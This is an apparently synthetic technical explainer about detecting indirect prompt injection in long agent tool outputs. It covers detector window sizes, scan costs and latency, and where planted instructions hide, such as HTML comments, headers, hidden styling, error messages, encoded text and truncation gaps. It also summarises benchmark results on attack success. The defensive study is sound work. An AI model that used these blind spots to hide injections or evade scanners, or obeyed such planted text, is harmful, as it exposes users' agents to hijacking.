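# Scanning large tool outputs for prompt injection on a limited budget

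## Tool outputs, injected instructions and the detectors that look for them

An LLM agent is a large language model that can call tools, which are programs that search the web, read files, query databases or send messages. After each step of a task, the model reads the text the tool returned, called the tool output, along with the rest of its context, and then chooses the next step. In prompt injection, someone who can write to a web page, an email or a database field puts an instruction there, and the agent may carry it out as though its user had asked for it.

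A common countermeasure is to have a second, usually much smaller model, called a detector, check each tool output before the agent reads it. This is easy for a short email but harder for long outputs. Language models process text in tokens, each a short word or a piece of a longer one. Most detectors can read a few hundred to a few thousand tokens per pass, while a single tool output can run to hundreds of thousands. The scanner then has to split the output into windows (stretches of consecutive tokens that the detector scores in one pass) and either run the detector on every window or skip some.

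### One step of an agent

Suppose a user asks an agent to find out why last night's backup failed on a company server. The request goes into the model's context, which is all the text the model reads when it produces its next output. The model responds with a tool call, a short structured message that names a tool and gives its arguments. In this case the tool reads files, and the argument is the path of the server's log. Ordinary software around the model runs the call and gets the log back as text.

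The scan belongs after the tool returns its output and before the model reads it. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (Liu, 2026), a comparison of fifteen detectors, describes the usual arrangement. The detector screens every tool output before it enters the context. If it flags one, the software either drops that output or stops the task and asks a human. Otherwise, the software appends the output to the context, and the model reads it along with the user's request and picks its next action, which may be another tool call or an answer to the user. Then the loop starts again.

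*LlamaFirewall* (Chennabasappa, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2025) presents a set of open-source guardrails that Meta runs in production. It gives the example of a travel-planning agent that loads a review site where an attacker has hidden an instruction. If the detector flags the instruction, the software drops the page before it reaches the agent. If the detector misses it, the agent may take over the attacker's goal, and the next chance to stop the attack comes when a second, larger model detects that the agent's reasoning has shifted from trip planning to the user's chat history.

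Some products keep flagged text instead of dropping it. According to *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, Anthropic's coding agent has a probe that scans file reads, web fetches and the output of shell commands. When the probe flags something, the agent still receives the text, along with a warning to treat it as suspect and stick to what the user asked for. A false alarm does less harm this way, but the model still reads any planted instruction.

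Web servers routinely record text that visitors send them, so a server log can contain an attack even though the company's own machine wrote it. Hirschberg (2026), in *Prompt Injection Through Tool Output Is Two Events (Your Screens Read One)*, argues that trust should depend on who can write to each field, whichever system stores it, and he lists log lines among the fields that most often carry outsiders' text into agents. He also points out that the detector sees only the returned text, before the agent has decided anything, and so cannot see the action that text will cause. Hirschberg's company sells software that watches agents' actions, which gives him a reason to stress this limit, but he is right that the detector runs before the agent decides what to do.

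### Terms and examples

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Injected instruction | Text that an outsider planted in a tool output to make the agent do something its user did not ask for | A log line that tells the agent to send a password file to an outside address |
| Detector | A model or rule that gives a piece of text a score for how likely it is to contain an injected instruction | A classifier gives an ordinary log line 0.01 and the planted line 0.97 |
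| Judge | A general-purpose language model prompted to act as a detector | A chat model reads the user's request and part of the log, then answers Yes or No |
| Threshold | The score at which the scanner starts to flag | At a threshold of 0.5, the scanner flags a text that scores 0.97 and passes one that scores 0.3 |
| Detection rate (true-positive rate) | The share of injected outputs that the scanner flags | The scanner flags 80 of 100 logs that contain a planted instruction: 80% |
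| False-positive rate | The share of harmless texts that the scanner flags, per window or per output | The scanner flags 5 of 500 harmless logs: 1% per output |

Real detectors produce scores as far apart as those in the second row, at least on easy cases. In the examples on Meta's *Llama Prompt Guard 2* documentation page, a two-word greeting scores 0.001 and a sentence telling the model to ignore its earlier instructions scores 1.000.

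Most text in between is harder to classify because whether an instruction is injected depends on who wrote it and why, and a reader can't see either from the text alone. For example, a log can legitimately contain a line that tells the administrator to run a repair command. A small classifier typically receives only the text, so it has to judge by the wording.

A judge can receive more. Liu gave two open models of 7 and 8 billion parameters the user's request together with one tool output, and asked whether the output contained text that tries to make the assistant do things the user had not asked for. The prompt told the models to answer No where the data merely describes a procedure or contains ordinary requests between people. To turn the answer into a score, Liu took the probabilities that the model assigned to the two possible first words and computed

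score = P(Yes) / (P(Yes) + P(No)),

so that a judge, like a classifier, yields a number between 0 and 1 to set against a threshold.

Raising a detector's threshold reduces false alarms but makes it miss more injections. Liu found that PIGuard, a small open detector, caught 73.1% of injected tool outputs from AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated agent tasks, and flagged 20.0% of harmless ones at its default threshold. With the threshold high enough to hold false alarms to 1%, it caught only 2.1% of injected outputs. These rates are per output. The unit matters a lot for long outputs, because a scanner that flags a log whenever any one of its windows scores high has hundreds of chances to raise a false alarm on that log.

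### Where the problem and the detectors came from

Early work on prompt injection assumed that the attacker was the user, who tried to talk a chatbot out of its restrictions or into revealing its hidden instructions. Any damage stayed mostly within that user's session. In *Not what you've signed up for*, Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) studied attacks by outsiders. If an application fetches web pages or emails and passes them to the model, an outsider can attack it without having access to it, by putting instructions where the application is likely to look. They named this indirect prompt injection, and it is the only kind that matters for tool outputs.

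Greshake and colleagues argued that retrieval blurs the line between data and instructions. A conventional program keeps the two apart, but a language model receives both as one run of text. They compared a model's processing of untrusted retrieved text to running arbitrary code. They demonstrated attacks on Bing's GPT-4-powered chat, on code-completion engines and on test applications of their own. In Microsoft's Edge browser, the chat sidebar could read the page the user had open, and instructions on that page influenced the model even when they were invisible to the user. They also observed that some systems left retrieved text unchecked by the filters then used on users' prompts, and they thought those filters were probably brittle anyway.

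Small classifiers for screening text came next. Meta's Prompt Guard, from 2024, is typical. Meta's *Prompt-Guard-86M* model card describes three labels: "jailbreak" for explicit attempts to override the model's instructions, "injection" for commands that seem out of place or addressed to a language model, and "benign" for everything else. Meta recommended that developers filter users' own messages only for jailbreaks, since people naturally give chatbots instructions, and filter third-party content for both jailbreaks and injections, since it should not normally contain anything resembling a prompt.

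The successor, Prompt Guard 2, came out in 2025 without the injection label. Meta explains on the *Llama-Prompt-Guard-2-86M* model card that it had found that objective "too broad to be useful". The new version marks a text as malicious only if it explicitly attempts to override earlier instructions. This is much narrower than the definition in the table above. Meta's own example of an injection in 2024, a line on a web page that asks the model to recommend one product over all others, contains no such override. Liu's measurements are consistent with the narrower aim. With false alarms held to 1%, the larger Prompt Guard 2 model caught 69.4% of injected outputs on AgentDojo, where the attacks are explicit instructions to the model, and 10.4% on BIPIA, a benchmark that plants less conspicuous requests in emails, tables and code answers. A builder who scans every token of a log with this detector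 can therefore still miss injected instructions that don't explicitly override earlier ones.

Liu sorts defences into three families, one of which is detectors. The other two do not depend on recognising an attack. One trains the agent's own model to ignore instructions in the data part of its input, as StruQ and SecAlign do. The other keeps untrusted data away from the component that plans actions, as CaMeL does, so that a planted sentence cannot influence the next tool call. The builder must retrain the model for the first or rebuild the agent around the separation for the second, and many people who deploy agents can do neither with a model they rent from someone else. A detector is the easiest of the three to adopt because it goes in front of an existing agent and changes nothing else. It removes some share of the attacks before the agent reads them, and Liu recommends using it alongside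 system-level defences, not in place of them.

### 512 tokens at a time

Both generations of Prompt Guard process up to 512 tokens per pass, roughly a page of prose. Meta advises developers to split longer text into segments and scan them in parallel. The fifteen detectors that Liu compared have limits ranging from 512 to 2,048 tokens.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* documentation page gives a maximum input of 922,000 tokens for the company's most capable model, about 1,800 times what Prompt Guard 2 can take in at once. *From Tool Orchestration to Code Execution* (2026) points out that the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting agents to tools, does not specify how much of a tool's output should reach the model, and that existing implementations put the whole output into the context.

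Some tools return more than any model can hold in its context. *Solving Context Window Overflow in AI Agents* (2025) describes an agent whose task began with a chemistry tool that computes an electronic grid from a molecule's description. The output was so large that the task failed as soon as the tool returned it. Passing such outputs through the context would have used about 20.8 million tokens per run on average. This case is extreme, and the output was data meant for another program. More ordinary outputs, such as logs, long documents and database exports, fit comfortably in a modern agent's context but are hundreds of times larger than a detector's window.

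How a detector handles text beyond its window depends on how its builder set it up, but truncation is common. Liu truncated inputs at the window limit for eleven of his fifteen detectors, following their model cards, and cut the text for the judges at 6,000 characters. If the detector truncates, the scanner returns a score for the whole output after processing only the beginning, and the score doesn't show that the rest was skipped. Anyone who takes over an existing scanner should first check whether it truncates.

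### The example used from here on

The backup log from the start of this section is 200,000 tokens long and contains one injected instruction of 120 consecutive tokens, about the length of a short paragraph. The rest of the log is harmless. The agent's model can read the whole log in a single step, but the detector reads only 512 tokens at a time.

The instruction makes up 0.06% of the log. A detector that truncates its input would read only the first 0.26% and pass or flag the whole log on that basis. Scoring the whole log takes at least 391 windows laid end to end. One of them contains the instruction, or two if a boundary splits it. In a window that holds all of it, the instruction takes up nearly a quarter of the text, which gives the detector plenty of evidence. But the defender does not know beforehand which window that is, or whether the log contains an instruction.

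## What a full scan costs, and how to make the output smaller first

The cost of a scan depends mostly on how many windows the detector has to score. Write L for the length of the output in tokens, W for the length of a window and S for the stride, which is the distance between the starts of two neighbouring windows. For an output longer than one window, the number of windows is

n = 1 + (L − W) / S,

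with the fraction rounded up. The backup log has L = 200,000 and Prompt Guard 2 has W = 512. With windows laid end to end, S is also 512, the fraction comes to 389.6, and n = 391. With S = 256, neighbouring windows overlap by half and n rises to 781, which doubles every cost below. (Whether the overlap is worth that is a matter for "Dividing a long output into windows".)

Price and time both follow from n:

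price = n × W × price per token

time = (n / batch size, rounded up) × time per batch

A batch is a group of windows that the hardware processes together. The first formula applies when a hosting company charges per token. A builder who runs the detector on rented or owned machines pays for computing time instead.

### The price of one pass over the log

Groq, which hosts open models, lists the larger Prompt Guard 2 model at $0.04 per million tokens on its *Prompt Guard 2 86M* documentation page. The log's 391 windows contain 200,192 tokens, so a full scan costs $0.008. The smaller model is listed at $0.03 per million tokens on Groq's *Llama Prompt Guard 2 22M* page, so the same scan costs $0.006.

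Reading the log once with the agent's own model costs a hundred times as much as the scan. Anthropic's *Pricing* page lists Claude Opus 5.5, which the company recommends for long-running agent work, at $4 per million input tokens, so one read costs $0.80.

That ratio depends on the agent's model. In September 2026, OpenAI charged $10 per million input tokens for GPT-6 Astra, or $20 for long-context requests, so reading the log with Astra costs 250 or 500 times as much as scanning it. OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna costs only $0.10 or $0.20 per million, so the scan adds 40% or 20% to the price of reading the log.

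The comparison so far covers only the first reading, but the log stays in the agent's context, so the model processes it again at every later step. Providers reduce this cost with prompt caching, in which they store the processed form of text the model has already read and charge less to reuse it. For Opus 5.5, Anthropic charges $0.20 per million cached tokens, so the log adds $0.04 to each later step. That is five times the cost of the whole scan, which needs to run only once.

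A judge needs a longer formula, because every window has to travel with instructions and usually with the user's request, and because the judge writes an answer:

price = n × [(W + P) × input price + A × output price],

where P is the length of the accompanying text and A the length of the answer. With P = 300, windows of 512 tokens are wasteful, since more than a third of what the judge reads is the same instructions over again. A judge can take longer windows. At W = 4,000 the log makes 50 windows, and the judge reads 215,000 tokens in total. If it answers with a single word, the output costs next to nothing.

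| Model and task | Input price per million tokens | Cost for the 200,000-token log |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt Guard 2 22M, 391 windows | $0.03 | $0.006 |
| Prompt Guard 2 86M, 391 windows | $0.04 | $0.008 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 as judge, 50 windows | $0.10 | $0.022 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 as judge, 50 windows | $2 | $0.43 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 as judge, 50 windows | $4 | $0.86 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 as the agent, one reading | $4 | $0.80 |

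A large judge roughly doubles the cost of reading the log. A small one costs less than three times as much as the classifier, which is fairly new. *PromptSleuth* (Wang, Zhang and Gu, 2025) listed GPT-5-mini at $0.25 per million input tokens and GPT-4.1-mini at $0.80. Anthropic's *Claude Haiku 5.5* page lists classification among the model's intended uses, but this is a vendor's recommendation, and a builder should measure a small judge's detection rate before relying on it. *PromptSleuth* found GPT-4.1-nano, the smallest model of its family, too weak to detect complex injections reliably.

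Haiku 5.5 costs $0.10 per million input tokens for prompts of up to 100,000 tokens and $0.50 for longer prompts, so sending the whole log in one request would cost $0.10, nearly five times as much as sending it in 50 pieces. Output tokens cost five times as much as input tokens. A judge that writes 500 tokens of reasoning for each of 391 short windows would add about $0.10, three times the cost of its input.

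The large discounts rarely help, because they apply only to requests that can wait. Anthropic takes 50% off requests that it may process later in a batch, and a newer price list, OpenAI's *Flagship models*, offers 30% off for results within two hours and 40% off for results within eight. An agent that is waiting for a log can't use these discounts, but they suit text that a company can scan in advance, such as the documents in an internal library.

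### How long the agent waits

Chennabasappa and colleagues timed both Prompt Guard 2 models on an Nvidia A100, a data-centre GPU. The larger model took 92.4 milliseconds to score one 512-token window, and the smaller took 19.3. Scoring the log's 391 windows one at a time would take 36 seconds with the larger model and 7.5 with the smaller. The smaller model is only a quarter cheaper at Groq but nearly five times as fast. It also misses more attacks. On Meta's own English test of jailbreak prompts, with false alarms held to 1%, it caught 88.7% of attacks, while the larger model caught 97.5%.

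The table applies these figures to outputs of ordinary sizes. The first three lengths are Anthropic's estimates for an average web page, a large documentation page and a PDF research paper.

| Output | Tokens | Windows | Scan price (86M) | Time, one window at a time (86M / 22M) | One reading by Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web page | 2,500 | 5 | $0.0001 | 0.5 s / 0.1 s | $0.01 |
| Documentation page | 25,000 | 49 | $0.001 | 4.5 s / 0.9 s | $0.10 |
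| Research paper | 125,000 | 245 | $0.005 | 23 s / 4.7 s | $0.50 |
| Backup log | 200,000 | 391 | $0.008 | 36 s / 7.5 s | $0.80 |

No window depends on another, so a scanner can score them in parallel. Eight A100s would scan the log in about 4.5 seconds. Batching on a single GPU also helps, but the speedup depends on the hardware, so a builder has to measure it. If a batch of 32 windows takes four times as long as one window, the log's 13 batches would take 0.37 seconds each, or 4.8 seconds in total.

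Other detectors differ widely in speed. *Adversarial Prompt Evaluation* (2025) gives timings per prompt on a V100, an older Nvidia GPU. A small classifier from the company Protect AI took 18 milliseconds. Llama Guard 2, a much larger safety classifier that occupies 16 gigabytes of memory, took 141 milliseconds. SmoothLLM, a defence in which a language model writes full responses, took 18 seconds. If each window took as long as one of those prompts, scanning the log would take 7 seconds with the Protect AI classifier, 55 seconds with Llama Guard 2 and nearly two hours with SmoothLLM, though full windows may well take longer.

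Wang and colleagues measured how long a request to a commercial model takes with and without detection by a language-model judge. Their detector, PromptSleuth, uses a language model to summarise each task in the trusted instructions and in the untrusted text in two to five words. It flags the untrusted text if any of its tasks is unrelated to the trusted ones. They compared it with PromptArmor, an earlier detector that also prompts a language model. As a baseline, they sent the model a trivial one-line question.

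| | GPT-4.1-mini | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Trivial question, no detection | 1.54 s | 5.60 s |
| PromptArmor | 1.63 s | 13.15 s |
| PromptSleuth | 1.78 s | 13.61 s |

These figures show how long one judge call took in 2025, but not how much detection would slow an agent down in relative terms, because the baseline is not a step of an agent. Scanning the log's 50 long windows one after another with PromptArmor would take 11 minutes on GPT-5-mini and about 80 seconds on GPT-4.1-mini. Sending them all at once would take little longer than a single call, if the provider's rate limits allow 50 simultaneous requests. Wang and colleagues note that longer prompts take longer, so 4,000-token windows could be slower than this. The slower model was more accurate. With PromptSleuth on AgentDojo, GPT-5-mini missed 3.4% of injected prompts and GPT-4.1-mini missed 5.3%.

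So price alone is a poor reason to leave text unscanned if the detector is a small classifier and the agent runs on an expensive model, because the scan adds only about 1% to the cost of the first reading. Scanning can also stop attacks. When Chennabasappa and colleagues applied the larger Prompt Guard 2 model to recorded AgentDojo runs, the attack success rate fell from 17.6% to 7.5%, while the task completion rate fell only from 47.7% to 47.0%. They caution that those runs contain mainly one narrow kind of attack.

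Scanning only some of the windows makes sense when the scanner is a large judge, which costs as much as the agent's reading and so doubles the bill if it scans everything. It also makes sense when a user expects an answer within a second or two, which is too soon to scan 391 windows on one GPU. Very high volume is a less obvious case, because the scanner's bill grows in proportion to the agent's, but hardware runs short. A company whose agents read a million such logs a day would need about 420 A100s working around the clock to scan them with the larger Prompt Guard 2 model one window at a time, or about 90 with the smaller one. Batching would reduce both numbers.

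### Scanning only what the model will read

Price and time both grow with L, and in many systems L is larger than necessary. The scanner should run after every step that shortens or converts the output, so that it receives the text that will enter the model's context. If it runs directly after the tool, it may score 200,000 tokens, most of which the agent's software then discards.

Coding agents often shorten outputs themselves. Many cut shell command output at a fixed length and read long files a range of lines at a time. Some save a long output to a file and give the model only a short preview and the file's path. The limits differ between products and versions, so a builder should look up the current ones before estimating L. Where no limit exists, the builder can often set one. For example, Anthropic's web fetch tool has a parameter that caps how many tokens a fetched page can add to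 the context. Capping the backup log at 25,000 tokens would reduce the scan from 391 windows to 49.

A cap discards text that the agent may need, which could well include the reason the backup failed. Paging and saving to a file avoid that loss. With the log in a file, the agent can search for lines about errors and read only those and the lines around them. If that text comes to 3,000 tokens, the detector scores six windows. If the injected instruction is elsewhere in the log, the model never reads it, so the detector doesn't have to find it.

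This works only if the scanner checks every output that can return the saved text to the model, including file reads, shell commands that print part of the file, and scripts that quote from it. Reads from the agent's own working directory need scanning even though the files are local, because a saved log can still contain text from untrusted sources.

Sometimes the model doesn't need to read the output, as with the chemistry grid described earlier. Software can pass such data from one tool to the next and show the model only a reference to it. There is then nothing to scan until a later tool returns text derived from the data.

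Web pages contain a lot of markup, scripts and styling that an agent rarely needs. Converting a page to plain text before the scan shortens it and may also change the rate of false alarms (see "Setting thresholds and testing the scanner"). The agent must then receive exactly the converted text that the detector scored. In the travel-site example from Chennabasappa and colleagues, the attacker put the instruction in an HTML comment, which a browser does not display. A converter that drops comments removes that instruction, but if the agent still receives the original page, the instruction reaches it without being scanned.

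### Keeping only the fields that the task needs

Databases and web services usually return structured records, but an agent often needs only one or two of the fields. When the builder knows in advance which fields a task needs, a few lines of ordinary code can drop the rest at no cost. It makes sense to drop free-text fields such as descriptions and comments first, because they have the most room for an injected instruction.

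*Defense Against Indirect Prompt Injection via Tool Result Parsing* (Yu, Cheng and Liu, 2026) uses a language model to choose the fields when nobody can specify the task in advance. When the agent decides to call a tool, the ParseData module first asks the model what data it expects back, in what format and within what limits. For instance, a date should be in a date format, and an age should lie between 0 and 120. After the tool returns, a second request gives the model the output and this specification and asks it to extract the matching values. The agent receives only those values, so if it asked for a contact's email address, it doesn't see an injected paragraph in the contact's comment field.

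Extraction helps less when the task needs a long free text, such as an email to be summarised. For these cases, Yu and colleagues added a module called CheckTool, which shows the text to a language model and checks whether the model calls a tool in response. If the model calls one, the module either rejects the text or asks the model to remove the words that triggered the call. Otherwise, the text goes to the agent.

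Yu and colleagues tested the modules on AgentDojo's 97 user tasks, which cover banking, travel, Slack messaging and office work. They used three open models as agents and three styles of attack. The table shows the share of tasks completed without an attack, followed by the share of attacks that succeeded with the strongest style. The classifier in the second column is Protect AI's, set to reject any output it flags.

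| Agent's model | No defence | Classifier | ParseData | ParseData, then CheckTool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 61.9% / 26.5% | 39.2% / 4.1% | 54.6% / 4.5% | 48.5% / 0.5% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 49.5% / 22.2% | 34.0% / 5.3% | 38.1% / 1.7% | 28.9% / 0.0% |
| Qwen3 32B | 83.5% / 29.8% | 37.1% / 6.3% | 63.9% / 2.0% | 45.4% / 0.1% |

The two modules together stopped nearly every attack, but the agents completed between a fifth and nearly a half fewer tasks. ParseData alone looks like the better choice. All three models completed more tasks with it than with the classifier, and fewer attacks succeeded against two of them. CheckTool hurt Qwen3 most, which was the model that reasoned at the greatest length. According to Yu and colleagues, CheckTool misidentified ordinary data as triggers and deleted information that the task needed. A legitimate repair command in the backup log could cause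 the same mistake.

ParseData also fails when an attacker supplies a false value of the right kind. If an outsider plants a wrong email address for someone the user wants to pay, the address satisfies every format rule and the agent makes no unauthorised tool call. Yu and colleagues acknowledge this weakness but did not test it, because AgentDojo mainly tests for unauthorised tool calls.

The main drawback for long outputs is cost. ParseData shortens what the agent reads, but a language model still has to read the entire output first. If that model is Opus 5.5, extracting data from the log costs $0.80, the same as letting the agent read it, and CheckTool adds at least one more reading of the remaining text. Yu and colleagues report neither prices nor latencies, and they ran their models with a 64 KB context limit, far too small for the log. Splitting the log into pieces and extracting with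 a small model would cost about as much as scanning it with a small judge, but their results don't show how well that would work on a log this long.

### Reusing verdicts

Agents often read the same text repeatedly, such as a project's instructions file at the start of every session or a documentation page that hundreds of users ask about. The scanner can store the detector's score for each window with a hash of the window's text, a short fingerprint that changes if any character changes. When the same window comes up again, the scanner looks up the score instead of running the detector. Prompt caching saves less because the provider still runs the model on the new part of each request and charges a reduced price for the rest.

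If a log only grows at the end, reusing stored scores avoids almost all of the scanning. When the backup log gains 5,000 tokens overnight, its 390 full windows keep their scores, and the detector scores only 11 windows instead of 401. But if the server deletes old lines from the top, the remaining text shifts relative to the window boundaries and none of the stored hashes match. Starting each window at a consistent type of line, such as the first line of an hour, lets the windows match again after such a shift.

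The stored entry has to record everything the score depended on. For a classifier, that means the text and the detector version. For a judge that also read the user's request, the entry must include the request too, which makes matches much rarer. Storing the score as well as the verdict lets the builder change the threshold later without scanning again. A web address or file name can't replace the hash, because whoever controls a page can change its text after the first scan, or show one version to the scanner and another to the agent.

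## Where injected instructions sit in a tool output

A scanner can check the main text of every web page and still miss an injected instruction that reaches the model by another route. The table lists the places a builder should check and the usual reason scanners miss each one.

| Place | Why a scanner misses it |
|---|---|
| The middle and end of a long text | A detector that truncates its input reads only the beginning, and a scan of the first and last windows skips the middle |
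| One field among many records, such as a product name, a review or a calendar event's description | The records come from the company's own database, so the builder exempts the tool that returns them |
| HTML comments, attributes and page footers | Browsers don't display comments or most attributes, and cleaning rules often drop footers from the scanned copy while the agent receives the original |
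| Metadata and error messages | The scanner checks the tool's main result, while titles, file properties and errors reach the model through separate code |
| Encoded or invisible characters | The encoded text resembles nothing in the detector's training data, but the agent's larger model may be able to decode it |
| Later pages of a paged result | Each page comes from a new tool call, and the builder attached the scanner only to the first |
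| Text beyond the scanner's cut-off but within the agent's | The scanner and the agent's software shorten the output at different lengths |

The gap in the last row is the easiest to find. If the scanner stops after 10,000 tokens and the agent's software cuts the log at 25,000, the model reads 15,000 tokens that no detector has scored. A builder can catch this by recording how many tokens enter the detector and how many enter the model's context.

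Error messages are easy to overlook because the tool itself produces them, but they often quote the input that caused the error. When a database tool can't parse a date, its error message may repeat whatever a customer typed into the date field. An instruction can also go unnoticed for years in an HTML attribute, which is a setting inside a tag, such as the description of an image for blind visitors.

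For encoded text, the scanner can decode common formats, remove invisible characters and score the result. There is little evidence on how often attackers use encoding. The BIPIA benchmark has attack types named after ciphers and encodings, but *SoK* (2026), a classification of prompt injection attacks, describes BIPIA's injected sentences as plain commands, some of which ask the model for an altered answer. Good measurements are also hard to find for error messages and paged results. These places are on the list because of how agent software works.

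### Which places an outsider can write to

Where an attacker can place instructions depends on how much of the source they control. In *BrowseSafe*, Zhang, Tenenholtz and colleagues (2025) distinguish two kinds of attacker on the web. One owns or has taken over a website, and so controls everything the server sends, including HTML comments, attributes and metadata. The other can only post content on someone else's site, such as a product description or a visitor comment. Outside the web, injected instructions can arrive in emails, documents and calendar invites (Google, 2025). Anyone who knows an employee's address may be able to send one of these.

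Two surveys in 2026 looked for instructions that people had planted on public web pages. In April, Google published a search of Common Crawl, an archive that takes monthly snapshots of 2 to 3 billion pages. Google's researchers searched for known phrases, used the company's Gemini model to assess whether each match fitted the surrounding page, and then checked the results by hand. Most of the initial matches were harmless, because research papers and security articles quote injections to discuss them. The genuine injections were mainly pranks, guidance for AI summaries, promotion of the site's own business and attempts to keep AI agents away. A small number were written to steal data or delete files, and most of these looked like experiments.

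Google found 32% more injections in the malicious category in February 2026 than in November 2025. It gave no totals, so the increase could be a small number of pages.

Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026) counted injections on the web in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*. They searched 1.2 billion web addresses, about half of Common Crawl's October 2025 snapshot, for 3,963 known phrases and reviewed the matches. They found injections on 9,676 pages, or about 8 per million. They added more from Censys and Shodan, two search engines for internet-connected servers, for a total of 15,387 injections.

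| Where the injection was | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| HTTP response headers | 7,887 | 51% |
| Ordinary page elements, such as paragraphs | 4,608 | 30% |
| Structured data, mostly written for search engines | 1,996 | 13% |
| Comments in the page's code | 675 | 4% |
| Page metadata, such as titles and link previews | 221 | 1% |

HTTP response headers are short lines of metadata that a server sends before the page. Many web-reading tools return only the page, so injections in the headers never reach the model. An agent that downloads pages with shell commands may print the headers too, in which case the scanner has to cover them.

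People reading these pages would have seen almost none of the instructions, so a builder who inspects pages in a browser will miss most injections. Even in ordinary page elements, styling hid 2,703 of the 4,608, for example by making the text tiny or the same colour as the background. Only 236 were visible when Khodayari and colleagues loaded the pages in January 2026, and most of the others had disappeared by then. Of the visible ones, 69% were at the top left of the page and hardly any were in footers.

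Site operators wrote 78% of the injections. Another 20% were in content that platforms host for others, such as job postings, and 1.4% came from comments and similar user contributions.

These shares don't show where a determined attacker would write. 54 templates account for 95% of the injections, and one site operator can put the same header on thousands of pages. Many operators wanted to stop AI systems from copying their content or to disrupt the systems' processing, and only 13 injections tried to extract data. Both surveys relied on known phrases, so they would miss unusual wording, and Common Crawl leaves out pages behind a login. Neither survey covers emails, calendars or company databases, which supply many tool outputs.

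### Where agents follow an instruction

Yi, Kiciman and colleagues (2023) provided early evidence on position with the BIPIA benchmark, in *Benchmarking and Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Language Models*. They inserted instructions at the beginning, middle and end of short texts such as emails and news articles. On the four models they compared, attacks succeeded most often at the end and least often in the middle. They suggested that attacks at the end worked best because most instructions in the models' training data come at the end of a text. The models are now several generations old, and the texts were far shorter than a server log.

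*LongPIBench* (Liu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) tested injected instructions at different positions in documents of thousands to tens of thousands of tokens. The model reviewed papers, screened résumés, reviewed code and summarised email threads. Instructions in the middle or at the end succeeded more often than those at the front. In code review, the success rate rose from 53% on the first line to 87% on the last. Each task had 100 documents, so chance could explain a difference of a few percentage points but not one of 34.

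Injections at the end of the text worked well in both studies, but the middle was the weakest position in BIPIA and a strong one in LongPIBench, so a defender can't assume that the model will ignore the middle of a log. LongPIBench's documents are closer to the log in length, but its position test used Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, which processed each document in a single pass without tools. Liu and colleagues note that their results don't show why extra text weakens defences.

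Tests of fact retrieval from long texts suggest that position effects vary among newer models. In *Not All Needles Are Found* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3.2 copied facts out of long texts almost perfectly from any position. GPT-5 mini's accuracy fell to about 80% at the exact middle, and Claude Haiku 4.5 correctly answered only about half of the questions that required an inference when the facts were near the middle. Finding a fact is different from following an instruction, but a judge that reads very long windows and is less accurate in the middle could miss an injection there that the agent's own model follows.

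The kind of field matters as well as the position. *It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents* (2025) placed injections in different sections of profile pages on a networking site. Nearly all the successful attacks on Llama 4 Maverick were in the "About" section, where people describe themselves in free text. Telling the agent which section to use generally reduced the attack success rate, but in the "About" section the rate rose from 52% to 59%. So a builder who can't scan every field of a record has some reason to start with the free-text fields.

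The format of a page also affects how often models follow injections. Khodayari and colleagues took 100 of the injections they had found and asked 13 models to summarise the pages in four formats. The models followed 3.9% of the injections in plain text and 1.1% in HTML. This comparison is a little unfair, since a fifth of the HTML runs failed, mostly because the pages were too long for the models. But another format, a structured snapshot of the rendered page, rarely failed and also had a rate of 1.1%. Converting a page to plain text can remove the markup that shows a sentence was hidden, so the model sees it as an ordinary part of the page. Conversion still saves money, as the previous section explained, but it makes scanning the converted text more important.

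How often current agents follow injections depends heavily on what the attacker wants. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports a public competition in which 464 people made over 271,000 attempts against 13 models. Success required a harmful action and some concealment of it, and success rates ranged from 0.5% to 8.5%. In LongPIBench, the attacker wanted less conspicuous things, such as a high rating for a paper. The strongest hand-written attack, in which the text claims to come from someone in authority, succeeded in 61% of cases against GPT-5.6. Without any injection, the model produced the attacker's preferred result in 8% of cases.

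There is still no good test of how an injection's position matters in an output as long as the backup log. *MINE* (2026) introduces a benchmark it calls strictly long-context, but the texts average only 4,032 words, or roughly ten of the detector's windows. The effect of position within a sequence of tool calls, which matters for paged results, is also hard to assess. *Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents* (2026) varies which call returns the injection, but it uses only 20 scenarios, so each scenario accounts for five percentage points of the success rate.

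### Where detectors miss an instruction

An injected instruction can be easier or harder to detect depending on where it is in a page. BrowseSafe-Bench (Zhang et al., November 2025) tests this on 14,719 web pages, some harmless and some containing one of 11 types of injection.

They derived the page structures from tool outputs of a browser agent with millions of users. They made each page by wrapping anonymised text from a real website in one of eight styles of HTML. They then added harmless elements that resemble attacks, such as ordinary comments and hidden form fields, to nearly all the pages. Without these, a detector could learn to flag any page that contains a comment. Finally, they planted the injections, putting some directly into hidden places. For the others, a language model rewrote a visible paragraph, list item, table cell or footer so that the instruction matched the page's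 subject and style.

They tested 23 model configurations and reported balanced accuracy, the average of the detection rate and the share of harmless pages that the detector lets through. Random guessing scores 50%. The table shows the average over all configurations and the score of the larger Prompt Guard 2 model.

| Place of the injection | Test pages | Average | Prompt Guard 2 86M |
|---|---|---|---|
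| HTML comment | 127 | 91% | 77% |
| Text hidden by styling | 169 | 87% | 74% |
| Descriptive attributes, such as image descriptions | 105 | 87% | 68% |
| Visible paragraph | 1,028 | 75% | 50% |
| Visible footer | 15 | 69% | 50% |

Comments were easier than footers, but 15 footers are too few to show by how much, and Zhang and colleagues say the difference is probably not significant. There is much stronger evidence for the difference between comments and paragraphs, though part of that gap probably comes from the wording, because a language model had blended the visible injections into the page while the hidden ones were inserted unchanged. Across all placements, the average was about 85% for explicit commands and 75% for camouflaged ones.

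Prompt Guard 2 raised very few false alarms, so its score of 50% means it caught almost none of the injections in paragraphs. This fits its narrow focus on explicit overrides.

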